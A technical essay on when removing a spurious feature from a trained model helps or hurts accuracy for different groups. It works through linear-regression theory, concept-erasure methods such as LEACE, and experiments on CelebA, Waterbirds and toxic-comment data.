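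Disjoint features do give a guarantee if we also restrict the test inputs. In an appendix, Khani and Liang consider Σ = I, meaning that the core features all have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated. Since θ∗ᵀβ∗ = 0, the seen and unseen contributions to this inner product cancel:

θ∗ᵀ(I − Π)β∗ = −θ∗ᵀΠβ∗.

The target and the spurious feature therefore disagree in the unseen directions whenever they agree in the seen ones, so the sign condition always fails. Removing s then lowers the error, unless ŵ = 0, when it has no effect. The argument only requires θ∗ and β∗ to be at right angles, which is a weaker condition than disjointness.

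In the example with training input [1,1,−1], the core model's error under Σ = I is 2/3 and the full model's is 7/8. If z₁ and z₂ have correlation ρ in the test population, the errors become 2/3 − 4ρ/9 and 7/8 − 3ρ/4, so the full model has the lower error once ρ exceeds about 0.68. A correlation that high is fairly strong but not unusual for a feature that people worry about.

The exception in Corollary 1 is the case where β∗ is a nonzero multiple of θ∗. If θ∗ = kβ∗, then e_y = ke_s for every input, and w_g = k for every group with any error. With q = β∗ᵀΠβ∗, the weight on s is

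ŵ = kq/(1 + q),

which always lies between 0 and k. The full model's squared error is the core model's divided by (1 + q)², whatever the test group. With θ∗ = [2,2], β∗ = [1,1] and training input [1,0], q is 1 and the error falls to a quarter, as it did in the two-feature example at α = 1. But in this case s is just the target in different units. Few people would call such a feature spurious, so the exception has little practical use.

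### Balancing the spurious feature against the target

People rarely know θ∗ and β∗, but they can see how s and y are related in their data. A common remedy is to balance the data set so that s carries no information about y. Khani and Liang cite Dixon and colleagues (2018), who suggested adding comments until each identity term appears in as many toxic comments as non-toxic ones, and Wang and colleagues (2019), who found that models trained on balanced data can still be sensitive to the spurious feature.

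Corollary 2 of Khani and Liang shows that, for any given values of s and y where the values of y are not a constant multiple of those of s, we can find core features for a training set and two test sets, all with these values of s and y, such that removing s raises the error on one test set and lowers it on the other. Therefore, no statistic computed from s and y alone can show whether removing s will help.

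The paper's four-feature example has θ∗ = [1,0,1,0] and β∗ = [1,1,−1,−1]. The training inputs are [1,0,0,0] and [0,1,0,0]. Both have s = 1, but their targets are 1 and 0, so s carries no information about y. The model still gives s a weight of ŵ = 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

The core model's weights are [1,0,0,0], and the full model's effective weights are [1,0,−1/3,−1/3]. Group A in the table is the paper's test set, and Group B is a counterpart in which removing the feature does harm.

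| Data | Input | s | y | Core prediction | Full prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | [1,0,0,0] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | [0,1,0,0] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group A | [0,2,1,0] | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Group A | [0,2,0,1] | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Group B | [0,−2,1,−4] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group B | [−1,−1,1,−4] | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In group A, the average squared error is 1/2 for the core model and 17/18 for the full model. In group B, the core model is off by 1 on both inputs and the full model is exactly right. The three data sets have identical pairs of s and y.

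The general proof works for any values of s, including a balanced set, so the problem doesn't depend on s being constant as it is in this example. Suppose there are four training examples, one for each combination of s = ±1 and y = ±1. The features are z₁ = s, z₂ = y − s and z₃ = z₄ = 0, plus a fifth that is always zero, which keeps the number of features above the number of examples. On the first four features, the true weights are [1,1,1,0] and the spurious feature's weights are [1,0,0,1].

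In training, s and y are exactly uncorrelated, but s is a copy of z₁, which is needed to predict y. The minimum-norm fit splits the weight between s and z₁, so ŵ = 1/2. The correlation between s and y doesn't determine the weight on s, because the model uses s together with the other features.

The proof builds each test set by adding a vector at right angles to both θ∗ and β∗ to every training input. This leaves s and y unchanged but moves the inputs into unseen directions. The core model's error is z₃, and the full model's is z₃ − z₄/2. Adding [1,0,−1,−1] gives squared errors of 1 for the core model and 1/4 for the full model, while adding [1,−2,1,−1] gives 1 and 9/4. Both test sets are as well balanced as the training set.

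Corollary 2 has an exception like Corollary 1's. When the data are as far from balanced as possible, with y the same multiple of s throughout the training and test data, the full model is never worse.

Balancing can still be useful. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) notes that it sometimes works as well as more complex methods, but has in other cases produced models that were not fair, robust or optimal. The paper uses causal graphs to study how the effects of balancing depend on the process that generated the data. Corollary 2 requires this kind of additional information because the pairs of s and y are not enough.

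### How often removal does harm

Corollaries 1 and 2 show that certain guarantees don't exist, but not how often removal raises the error. In the proofs, the core features are chosen freely, and the test sets for Corollary 1 consist of copies of a single input. A real group usually varies in many directions, some favouring one model and some the other.

To estimate how often removal raises the error, we need a distribution over problems. Suppose the true weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance τ², while β∗, the training inputs and the test group are fixed. Then ŵ depends only on the seen part of θ∗, and w_g only on the unseen part, so the two are independent. If neither is always zero, their signs match half the time, and in some of those cases ŵ is too large for removal to raise the error. Removal therefore raises the error in fewer than half of such problems,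 for any β∗ and any test group.

In the two-feature example with β∗ = [1,α] and random true weights, the share is arctan(4/α)/π for positive α. This is 42% at α = 1, 35% at α = 2 and 25% at α = 4. On average over these problems, removal lowers the squared error by E[ŵ²]E[e_s²]. We should expect this because the core model is the best guess under exactly this prior.

If the true weights instead come from the full model's prior, with covariance proportional to I + β∗β∗ᵀ, removal at α = 2 raises the error in 62% of problems instead of 35%, and it also raises the average error. How often removal raises the error therefore depends on whether targets tend to correlate with the spurious feature in directions that training missed, which neither corollary addresses. Real spurious features are probably not a random sample, since people tend to notice the ones that correlate with the target.

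In one simulation, neutralising a spurious feature helped the groups it had hurt most. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses a synthetic data set where a spurious attribute matches the label in the majority groups and contradicts it in the minority groups. The lowest error on the worst-off group was 28.5%, from a model with too few weights to be overparameterised. Highly overparameterised models levelled off at around 55% on this measure, even though their average error was lower. When the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero, an overparameterised model achieved the lowest worst-group error.

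According to *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, a single model trained on data from several groups can show more bias between groups than separate models for each group would, even when the groups are balanced and there are no spurious correlations. A large gap between groups is therefore weak evidence that removing a particular feature would close it. Stopping training early or tuning the regularisation can reduce the extra bias.

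### Removing one of two spurious features

Models often have several spurious features, and people may know about only some of them. Khani and Liang give an example with true weights [2,2,2] on z, one training input, z = [1,0,0], and two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. In training, z₁, s₁ and s₂ all equal 1, and the target is 2. The minimum-norm fit gives each of them a weight of 2/3. Removing s₂ raises the weights on z₁ and s₁ to 1.

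| Spurious features in the model | Weight on s₁ | Effective weights | Squared error at [0,1,0] | Squared error at [0,0,1] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 | [2,−2,−2] | 16 | 16 |
| s₁ only | 1 | [2,−3,0] | 25 | 4 |
| Neither | – | [2,0,0] | 4 | 4 |

Removing s₂ helps groups that vary mainly in z₃, where s₂ was misleading. It hurts groups that vary mainly in z₂, because the model now relies more on s₁, which is misleading there. In general, a group's error rises when 3Σ₂₂ > 4Σ₂₃ + 4Σ₃₃. Removing both spurious features cuts the error to a quarter for every group, since (2z₂ + 2z₃)² is a quarter of (4z₂ + 4z₃)². For a group that varies only in z₂, removing s₂ therefore raises the error, and then removing s₁ as well lowers it below its original level.

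Proposition 3 gives the weights in general. If β₁ and β₂ are the vectors that determine s₁ and s₂, then

ŵ₁ = (θ∗ᵀΠβ₁ − ŵ₂β₁ᵀΠβ₂) / (1 + β₁ᵀΠβ₁).

Removing s₂ drops the term with ŵ₂, so the weight on s₁ changes by ŵ₂β₁ᵀΠβ₂/(1 + β₁ᵀΠβ₁). In the example, the change is (2/3)/2 = 1/3.

Removing one spurious feature can lower the weight on the other, although the Stanford AI Lab post presents greater reliance on the remaining feature as a general result. The paper's discussion is about spurious features that are positively correlated in the seen directions. Suppose instead that the training inputs are [1,0,0] and [0,1,0], and the first two entries of θ∗, β₁ and β₂ are [1,1], [1,0] and [−1,2]. With both spurious features, the weight on s₁ is 7/11, or about 0.64, and the weight on s₂ is 3/11. Removing s₂ lowers the weight on s₁ to 0.5. The two features partly offset each other here, so the model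 puts more weight on s₁ when it also uses s₂.

### When s can change independently

So far, s has always equalled β∗ᵀz in the test data. This may change if someone tampers with s or the model moves to a setting where the relationship is different. To measure how badly a model could do in that case, Khani and Liang define the robust error. For each test input, they keep z and y fixed, set s to the value in an allowed range that gives the largest error, and average these errors over the inputs. The core model doesn't use s, so its robust error is the same as its ordinary error.

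According to Proposition 2, the full model's robust error is at least as high as the core model's, even for groups where the full model has the lower ordinary error. The proposition assumes that no input has a norm above γ and that s can take any value between −γ‖β∗‖ and γ‖β∗‖.

In the proof, the two models' predictions differ by ŵ times the gap between s and its estimate, (Πβ∗)ᵀz, so they agree when s equals the estimate. (The preprint has I − Π instead of Π at this step, but then the terms don't cancel.) The estimate is always within the allowed range because a projection cannot lengthen a vector. So for every input, the full model's error at the worst allowed value of s is at least as large as the core model's error.

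In the two-feature example at α = 2, the full model predicts z₁ + s, which is exactly right when s = z₁ + 2z₂. If s can instead take any value in the range allowed by γ = 1, about −2.24 to 2.24, the full model's squared error can reach 10.5 on the input [1,0] and 17.9 on [0,1]. The core model's squared errors on these inputs are 0 and 4. On test data with equal numbers of the two inputs, the full model has an ordinary error of 0 and a robust error of 14.2, while the core model has an error of 2 on both measures.

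The result depends on which values the spurious feature can take. Many spurious features, such as whether a photograph shows earrings, take only the values 0 and 1. The inequality still holds for an input if (Πβ∗)ᵀz lies between 0 and 1, because at least one of the two values then gives an error as large as the core model's. Otherwise it can fail. For example, at α = 2, the input [−1,1] has s = 1, y = 0 and (Πβ∗)ᵀz = −1. The core model predicts −2, for a squared error of 4. The full model predicts 0 with the true value of s and −1 with s changed to 0, so its squared error is at most 1.

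## Removing a feature from trained classifiers

Khani and Liang also compared full and core models on three data sets where the assumptions of their linear theory do not hold. They trained each model 50 times and reported the averages.

Khani and Liang built the first data set, Double-MNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each input is two digit images side by side. The target is the digit on the left, and the spurious feature is the label of the digit on the right, which is the same digit in 90% of pairs. The second data set, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. The target is whether the person wears lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether they wear earrings. For both, Khani and Liang trained a two-layer neural network with 128 hidden units on 1,000 labelled examples.

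The third data set consists of Wikipedia comments that human raters labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious features are 17 identity terms, such as "gay", "black" and "Chinese". The model is a logistic regression on word frequencies, trained on 500 labelled comments.

In the two image data sets, the full model receives the pixels and the spurious feature as an extra input, while the core model receives only the pixels. The pixels still show the earrings and the right-hand digit, much as z still determines s in the linear setup. In the comment data set, a placeholder replaces each identity term, so the core model loses that information.

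### Accuracy by group

The last column gives the full model's robust accuracy, measured with the spurious feature at its worst value for each example.

| Test group | Share of test data (%) | Full model (%) | Core model (%) | Full model, feature altered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double-MNIST, all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 47.3 |
| Same digits | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 49.6 |
| Different digits | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 24.4 |
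| CelebA, all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 66.7 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 58.7 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 33.3 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 79.6 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 76.4 |
| Toxic comments, all | 100 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 74.9 |

Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, but accuracy rose 26 points for people who wear only earrings and fell 11 points for people who wear both earrings and lipstick. For people who wear only one of the two, altering the feature does not reduce accuracy further, because its true value is already misleading.

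The drop in average accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the test data. If the four CelebA groups were equally large, removing the earrings feature would raise average accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. On Double-MNIST, removal would raise average accuracy if the two digits agreed in fewer than about 86% of test pairs, assuming accuracy within each group stayed the same.

In the CelebA comparison, setting the multiplier for the earrings input to zero turns the full model into the core model. If Khani and Liang tuned that multiplier to maximise average accuracy, the full model was almost bound to do at least as well as the core model on average.

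Khani and Liang grouped the comments by the term they contained and whether they were toxic, which gave 34 groups. Removing the terms reduced the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy from 70.1 points to 28.4 among the toxic groups, and from 20.5 to 1.8 among the non-toxic groups. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", falling by 40 points on toxic comments and rising by 19 on non-toxic ones. The full model had evidently used the word itself as evidence of toxicity, which helped it catch abuse but also led it to flag harmless comments.

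These group results show that the full models rely on the spurious feature, but they don't show why. Any classifier that takes earrings as a sign of lipstick will do better on people for whom the two agree. The linear theory is more specific because it defines groups by how much they vary in each unseen direction. Nobody measured those directions here.

In the comments data, removal had a large effect for some terms ("male", "Chinese") and a small one for others ("straight", "young"), and the size of the effect did not follow the ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments containing the term. This fits the theoretical result that the relation between s and y is not enough to predict the effect of removal, but it is weak evidence because some terms are rare. A term that appears in 30 toxic comments out of about 11,000 would appear in one or two toxic comments among the 500 labelled examples.

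### More training data, and one attribute fewer

Two further tests examine the mechanism more directly. In the first, Khani and Liang trained on more Double-MNIST examples, and the gap between the full and core models shrank for pairs of both equal and different digits. They attribute this to the larger training set covering more directions, so the choice among perfect fits matters less.

The training set sizes are roughly consistent with this explanation. A pair of digit images has 1,568 pixels, so 1,000 examples leave at least 568 directions of pixel space unseen, while 50,000 could cover every direction in which the images vary. But a neural network is not linear in the pixels, so its responses can be undetermined even when the images cover all of pixel space. The test also can't distinguish directions that are missing from the training data from those that appear too rarely. Anything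 that favors small weights, such as a ridge penalty, would also make a model rely on a convenient cue until it had been trained on enough digits.

The second test used two spurious features for CelebA, hair colour and earrings. Khani and Liang then dropped hair colour and measured how much the model relied on earrings. Their paper calls the remaining attribute "necklace" in the table, hair colour in the caption and earrings in the text. Earrings is probably correct, because the results for the model with only this attribute are identical, in every group, to those of the earlier model with earrings.

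| Spurious features in the model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with earrings altered (%) | Difference (points) | Accuracy for people with only earrings (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hair colour and earrings | 83.9 | 68.5 | 15.4 | 37.0 |
| Earrings only | 83.5 | 66.7 | 16.8 | 33.3 |

So the model relied more on earrings after losing hair colour, and the group that earrings misled most did worse. (The text describes this group as people with lipstick but no earrings, whose accuracy also fell, from 81.8% to 79.6%, but was never the lowest.) The 1.4-point increase is small, though larger than the standard deviation of 0.4 that Khani and Liang report for each of the two altered accuracies.

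The linear theory allows this result but doesn't require it, since removing one spurious feature can also lower the weight on another. The result isn't specific to unseen directions either, because leaving out one of two correlated predictors usually changes the weight on the other even in ordinary regression with plenty of data.

### Other reasons for a drop in accuracy

The Stanford AI Lab post suggests a different remedy for each explanation of a drop in accuracy. If the core features are too noisy, the remedy is better features, such as sharper photographs. If the removal damages the core features, the remedy is a more accurate method of removal, and if training leaves directions unseen, it is more varied data. Applying a remedy that doesn't match the cause may not help.

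Noise probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy on Double-MNIST. With 50,000 training examples, the network reached 98.3% accuracy, far above the 90% available from the right-hand label alone, so the images determine nearly every answer. Damage can't explain the drop, because the core model receives both images intact. Double-MNIST is therefore the best evidence of the three for an effect of limited training data, although its drop in average accuracy is the smallest.

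For CelebA, removing the feature again leaves the photograph unchanged, but the photograph may not always show clearly whether someone is wearing lipstick. Khani and Liang report no result with a large training set that would settle this.

The comments are the weakest case. Some are toxic when they mention one identity but not another, so replacing the term deletes information needed to classify them correctly. Some labels are also biased. For example, raters labelled "username is gay" as toxic. When raters react to an identity term, a model that uses the term will agree with them more often, so its measured accuracy will be higher even if it is no better at recognising toxicity. Khani and Liang accept that part of the drop in accuracy on this data set is inherent and that more unlabelled data would not fix it.

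### When removal damages other features

In larger models, a spurious feature is usually part of a representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from its input, rather than a separate input that can be left out. Removing the feature means changing those numbers. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) examines a common method for doing this. The method trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the unwanted concept from the representation, then projects the representation onto the directions at right angles to the probe's weights. It repeats these steps until a new probe can no longer predict the concept.

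The method assumes that the probe uses only the features that belong to the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe often uses other features too, even when the concept's features are sufficient. They study the max-margin probe, which has the smallest weights that score every positive example at least 1 and every negative example at most -1. For example, suppose the representation is two numbers, the first for the task and the second for the concept, and the sign of each gives its label.

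| Representation | Task label | Concept label | Representation after projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [1,1] | + | + | [0,0] |
| [−1,−1] | − | − | [0,0] |
| [−1,3] | − | + | [−2,2] |
| [1,−3] | + | − | [2,−2] |

The weights [0,1] predict the concept perfectly from its own feature. But the weights [½,½] also give every example a score of ±1 with the correct sign, and their squared length is ½ instead of 1. The max-margin probe therefore puts half of its weight on the task feature. The full model in linear regression uses s for the same reason.

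Projecting out the direction [1,1] then replaces the first number, z₁, with (z₁ − z₂)/2. Before the projection, a task classifier that uses only z₁ was right on all four examples. After it, the classifier's input is zero for the first two examples, and its output now depends on the concept, which it did not use before.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on three real data sets, with representations from the language model RoBERTa, and on a synthetic one, with simpler word vectors. They trained the initial classifiers on examples that all shared one value of the concept, so the classifiers did not use it and correct removal should have changed nothing. On MultiNLI, where the task is to recognise contradictions and the concept is the presence of negation words, repeated projection reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the task and concept labels were at all correlated in the probe's training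 data. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In the synthetic data, with the two labels agreeing in 80% of examples, changing the concept already shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when its accuracy first dropped.

The classifier stayed fixed in these experiments while the representation changed, so switching to a different perfect fit to the training data did not cause its loss of accuracy.

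### A loss with no unseen directions

LEACE, a gentler method, changes a representation as little as possible while making its average the same for both values of an attribute. He, Li and colleagues applied it to 19,237 chest X-rays in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. After erasure, a linear classifier's AUROC (the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

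Most of this loss occurs because pneumothorax is much more common in images with a tube (about 88%) than in those without (11%). Suppose that, in both groups, a pneumothorax raises the classifier's average score by d. The group with tubes would then have an average score 0.77d higher. LEACE removes this difference by subtracting 0.77d from the score of every image with a tube. A treated pneumothorax then scores only 0.23d above an image with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, down from d.

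The opposite comparison, between an untreated pneumothorax and a tube without a pneumothorax, becomes easier, with a gap of 1.77d. But it makes up less than 1% of all comparisons between positive and negative cases, while the comparison that becomes harder makes up 39%. In the experiment, the AUROC against images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614 for treated cases, but only from 0.886 to 0.808 for untreated cases.

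This argument does not involve unseen directions. The linear classifier had 768 features and roughly 11,000 training images, so it was not overparameterised. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four image models, and predicted the loss between groups quite accurately from statistics computed before erasing anything (R² of 0.92 to 0.96). A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore not by itself evidence for the unseen-direction account, even if some groups lose much more than others.

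The damage also depends on the type of classifier. A small neural network trained on the same erased X-ray representations lost only 0.021, because LEACE prevents only linear classifiers from detecting the attribute. When He and colleagues modified the method to remove tube information separately within each diagnosis, the linear classifier lost 0.042 instead of 0.176.

### Evidence from larger models

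Some recent studies find the same tradeoff between groups that Khani and Liang found. Much of this work uses Waterbirds, a set of images in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) found that removing too much of a spurious feature from a trained classifier changes which group it does worst on. The method edits a trained model, so this result doesn't test the unseen-direction account, which concerns how refitting a model without the feature changes it.

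Gains for some groups don't always come with losses for others. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports large gains for the two worst Waterbirds groups with no loss for the others. Its models classify images without training on the task, so the account doesn't apply to them.

Removing a feature can also raise average accuracy. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, kept only the 100 of 2,048 coordinates that responded most to the bird rather than the background, and retrained a linear classifier on them. Average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 83.1% to 88.0%, and worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. This is consistent with the small drops in Khani and Liang's experiments, because their test data kept the correlation from training,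 whereas mismatched backgrounds are far more common in the Waterbirds test set than in its training set.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used LEACE to erase spurious features from two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. On CivilComments, a large set of comments labelled for toxicity, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 65.4% for BERT and from 55.7% to 64.6% for RoBERTa. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups, which deletes nothing, did better, at about 72% for both. On MultiNLI, erasure lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points. On a related test set, BERT lost 18 points and RoBERTa lost 2, although both had trained on the same examples. That difference suggests damage to other features more than a shortage of training data, though Ravuru and Srivastava verified, and so could erase, a different set of features in each model.

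Ravuru and Srivastava also compared two sets of spurious features with a method that discourages a classifier from relying on them. With the set that included identity terms, the classifier was more accurate on non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities in the data and less accurate on toxic comments about each. Khani and Liang found changes in the same directions for "gay".

Incomplete removal complicates such comparisons. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that models which mask the background only after computing image features reach about 76% on a Waterbirds variant, even with perfect masks, because the features contain information about the background. A model that masks the image earlier reached 86.2%. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), stronger removal often requires deleting a large part of the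 representation, which may make the rest less useful.

Accuracy gaps between groups may also come partly from a few neurons that memorise unusual training examples, according to *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025). A training method that masks 0.01% of the neurons raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 24 points on Waterbirds and CelebA.

None of these studies includes a direct test, which would be fairly easy with a linear model on fixed representations. Researchers could compute Π from the training inputs, predict how removing a feature changes each group's squared error, and compare the prediction with the actual change, both for training sets with fewer examples than features and for training sets with more.

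Two of the studies support parts of the account. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) used representations that do not vary with the background, and found almost the same robustness whether bird and background matched in 95% or 100% of the Waterbirds training images. At 100%, the two always occur together in training, so a minimum-norm fit would normally divide the weight between them. Removing the background leaves the weight on the bird, the correct feature here. The information needed to separate the two came from a pretrained model, because the labelled images could not supply it.

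Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, kept every feature but rescaled the representation so that all directions had equal variance. A max-margin classifier can use a high-variance feature with a small weight, so it tends to rely on such features, including spurious ones. Whitening removes this bias. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time in training but 50% in testing, and its scale was five times that of the core feature. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy on the worst group when there were fewer noise features than examples. Accuracy was lower when there were more, but still far better than without whitening.

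## Spurious features that are only correlated with the core

In the linear examples so far, the core features determined the spurious feature exactly. Most spurious features are only correlated with the core. Photographs of boats usually have water in the background, but the boat does not determine the background. Bombari and Mondelli give the example of a neural network that misclassifies a swimmer in the ocean as a boat because the training images showed water only behind boats.

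The theory covers linear regression on inputs with a core part z and a spurious part s, either of which can be a vector. The target is θ∗ᵀz plus noise, so s doesn't help predict the target once z is known, but s is correlated with z and therefore with the target. A linear model predicts θᵀz + wᵀs, and the ideal weights are θ = θ∗ and w = 0.

To measure a model's reliance on s, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core part of a test input with the core part of an independent input. They then compute the covariance between the model's output and the original target. The new core part carries no information about that target, so any covariance comes through s. For a linear model, this spurious reliance is

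C = wᵀΓ_sz θ∗,

where Γ_sz contains the covariances between the spurious and core features.

### How a penalty creates reliance

With enough data to determine every weight, least squares without a penalty has zero spurious reliance on average (Proposition 4.1). Noise in the targets shifts the weights fitted to any particular training set, but their average is exactly [θ∗, 0] because least squares is unbiased. If a feature is exactly redundant, no amount of data can determine every weight, so the result doesn't apply.

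A ridge penalty removes this guarantee. According to Theorem 1, when there are many features and examples, C is close to the value for the weights

[θ̄, w̄] = (Γ + κI)⁻¹Γ[θ∗, 0].

Here Γ is the covariance matrix of all the features, core and spurious together, and I is the identity matrix. The number κ measures how strongly the fit shrinks the weights. It depends on the penalty λ and the number of examples n through

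λ = κ(n − tr[Γ(Γ + κI)⁻¹]).

The trace is at most the number of weights, so κ is close to λ/n when examples greatly outnumber weights.

Along a principal direction of the inputs with variance e, the fit keeps a fraction e/(e + κ) of the true weight. The true weights involve only core features, but the principal directions usually mix core and spurious features. Shrinking these directions by different amounts therefore puts some weight on s.

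In the paper's two-dimensional example, z represents a digit and s its colour. Suppose that both have variance 1, their correlation is α, and θ∗ = 1. The principal directions are then [1,1] and [1,−1], with variances 1 + α and 1 − α, and the formula gives

θ̄ = (1 + κ − α²)/((1 + κ)² − α²),

w̄ = ακ/((1 + κ)² − α²), and C = αw̄.

With α = 0.8, the results are:

| κ | Weight on z | Weight on s | Spurious reliance C | Ratio of the weights, w̄/θ̄ |
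| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.973 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.807 | 0.140 | 0.112 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.71 |

The weights satisfy w̄ = α(1 − θ̄)/(1 + κ). The penalty shrinks the weight on z, which leaves (1 − θ̄)z of the target unexplained, and s can predict part of that.

C is highest at κ = √(1 − α²), which is 0.6 here, and then falls because a strong penalty shrinks both weights. But the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight keeps rising towards α. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output depends on this ratio, so its decisions can depend more on s even as C falls.

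### Variance and predictability

Two properties of the spurious part affect how much reliance the penalty creates. If s has variance v instead of 1, the formula becomes

C = α²vκ / (κ² + (1 + v)κ + v(1 − α²)).

The term v(1 − α²) is the conditional variance of s given z, and C rises with κ until κ² reaches this value. When κ is small, C is approximately κα²/(1 − α²), so reliance grows faster when z predicts s better. The variance v does not affect this approximation, but it does affect the peak of C. With α = 0.8, the peak rises from 0.09 at v = 0.25 to 0.20 at v = 1 and 0.35 at v = 4.

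Bombari and Mondelli's Proposition 5.1 extends this to many features. Its bounds use the largest variance of s in any direction and the conditional variance of s given z. A simple bound of this kind is C ≤ Var(θ∗ᵀz) · m/(κ + r), where m is the largest variance of s in any direction and r is its smallest conditional variance given z. The fit therefore can't rely much on a spurious part that varies little in every direction unless z predicts that part almost perfectly.

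Researchers often call high-variance features "simple" and the tendency to use them "simplicity bias". In the linear model with known covariances, a penalty makes the fit rely on the spurious feature, and whitening completely removes this reliance. Whitening gives every direction variance 1, so the penalty shrinks them all by the same factor, and the weights become θ∗/(1 + κ) on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one.

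Holstege and colleagues found that whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. They suggest that negation words, the spurious feature in that dataset, may not be simple in this sense.

Whitening leaves some reliance on the spurious feature when the core feature is noisy. In their simulation, the core and spurious attributes have correlation 0.8 in training, and each measurement has noise variance 0.01. With both features on the same scale, the theoretical weights after whitening are 0.973 on the core feature and 0.021 on the spurious one. These match the ridge weights in the table at κ = 0.01, because noise in the features adds the same amount to every variance, just as a ridge penalty does. But here the reliance is useful on data like the training data, because s contains information that the noisy core feature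 lacks.

### The penalty that suits ordinary test data

People usually choose λ to minimise error on held-out data from the training distribution. Bombari and Mondelli prove in Proposition 5.3 that this λ lies in an interval where C increases with λ. A slightly weaker penalty would therefore reduce reliance on the spurious feature but raise the ordinary test error.

In the two-feature example, suppose the noise in the targets has variance σ² and n is large. Along a principal direction with variance e, the expected error, apart from the noise in the test targets, is approximately

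[½κ²e + (σ²/n)e²] / (e + κ)².

The first term is the error from shrinking the true weight, and the second is from noise in the training targets. The derivative with respect to κ is e²(κ − 2σ²/n)/(e + κ)³, so the best value is κ = 2σ²/n for both directions. This is below the peak of C whenever 2σ²/n < √(1 − α²), which always holds with enough data. With σ² = 1, n = 20 and α = 0.8, the best κ is 0.1, which lowers the error from 0.100 to 0.081 and raises the average reliance from 0 to 0.112.

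The model without a penalty can do worse when the correlation changes. If the correlation between z and s flips from 0.8 to −0.8 in the test data, the expected error is about 0.46 without a penalty and 0.31 with κ = 0.1. The penalty still helps because the flip leaves the principal directions unchanged, and κ = 0.1 is the best value for each of them, whatever the variance of the test inputs. Without a penalty, a single model can also rely heavily on the spurious feature even though the average reliance is zero. The standard deviation of C across training sets is about 0.30, more than the highest value in the table.

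*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) describes a case where a penalty helps for this reason. The paper trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts and 4,096 features. Even a direction unrelated to the target has some chance correlation with it in the training data. Least squares gives such a direction a typical weight proportional to 1/(σ_v√n), where σ_v is the standard deviation of the activations along it and n is the number of training examples, so the directions with the least variation typically get the largest weights.

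Emneby and colleagues tested each probe by replacing an activation's component along the probe's direction with another person's value. They then compared the birth decade Llama predicted with that other person's decade. The squared error was 13.7 for the least-squares probe, the same as with no replacement, but 7.1 for the best ridge probe, even though the least-squares probe had predicted birth years more accurately on its training data. They also found that too strong a ridge penalty made the results worse again.

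Bombari and Mondelli's experiments on Gaussian data, Color-MNIST (handwritten digits with added colours) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) support their theory. However, the paper gives two different values for the correlation α in Color-MNIST. One figure caption has √(1 − α²) = 0.25, which makes α about 0.97, while the appendix has 1 − α² = 0.25, which makes it about 0.87. In the two-feature example, the peak of C would be 0.375 with the first value and 0.25 with the second.

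### Reliance without an explicit penalty

κ can be positive even when λ is zero. With fewer examples than weights, the equation for κ becomes tr[Γ(Γ + κI)⁻¹] = n, which has a positive solution. On average, the minimum-norm interpolator therefore has the same weights as a ridge fit with plenty of data.

Suppose the inputs consist of many independent pairs of features, each like the digit and its colour, and there are half as many examples as features. The equation then gives κ = √(1 − α²), which is the value that maximizes C. The minimum-norm fit therefore relies on the spurious features, on average, at least as much as a fit with any ridge penalty would, even if the targets contain no noise.

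In Theorem 2, Bombari and Mondelli show that an overparameterised random features model behaves like linear ridge regression with a larger penalty. A random features model is a network whose first layer is random and fixed.

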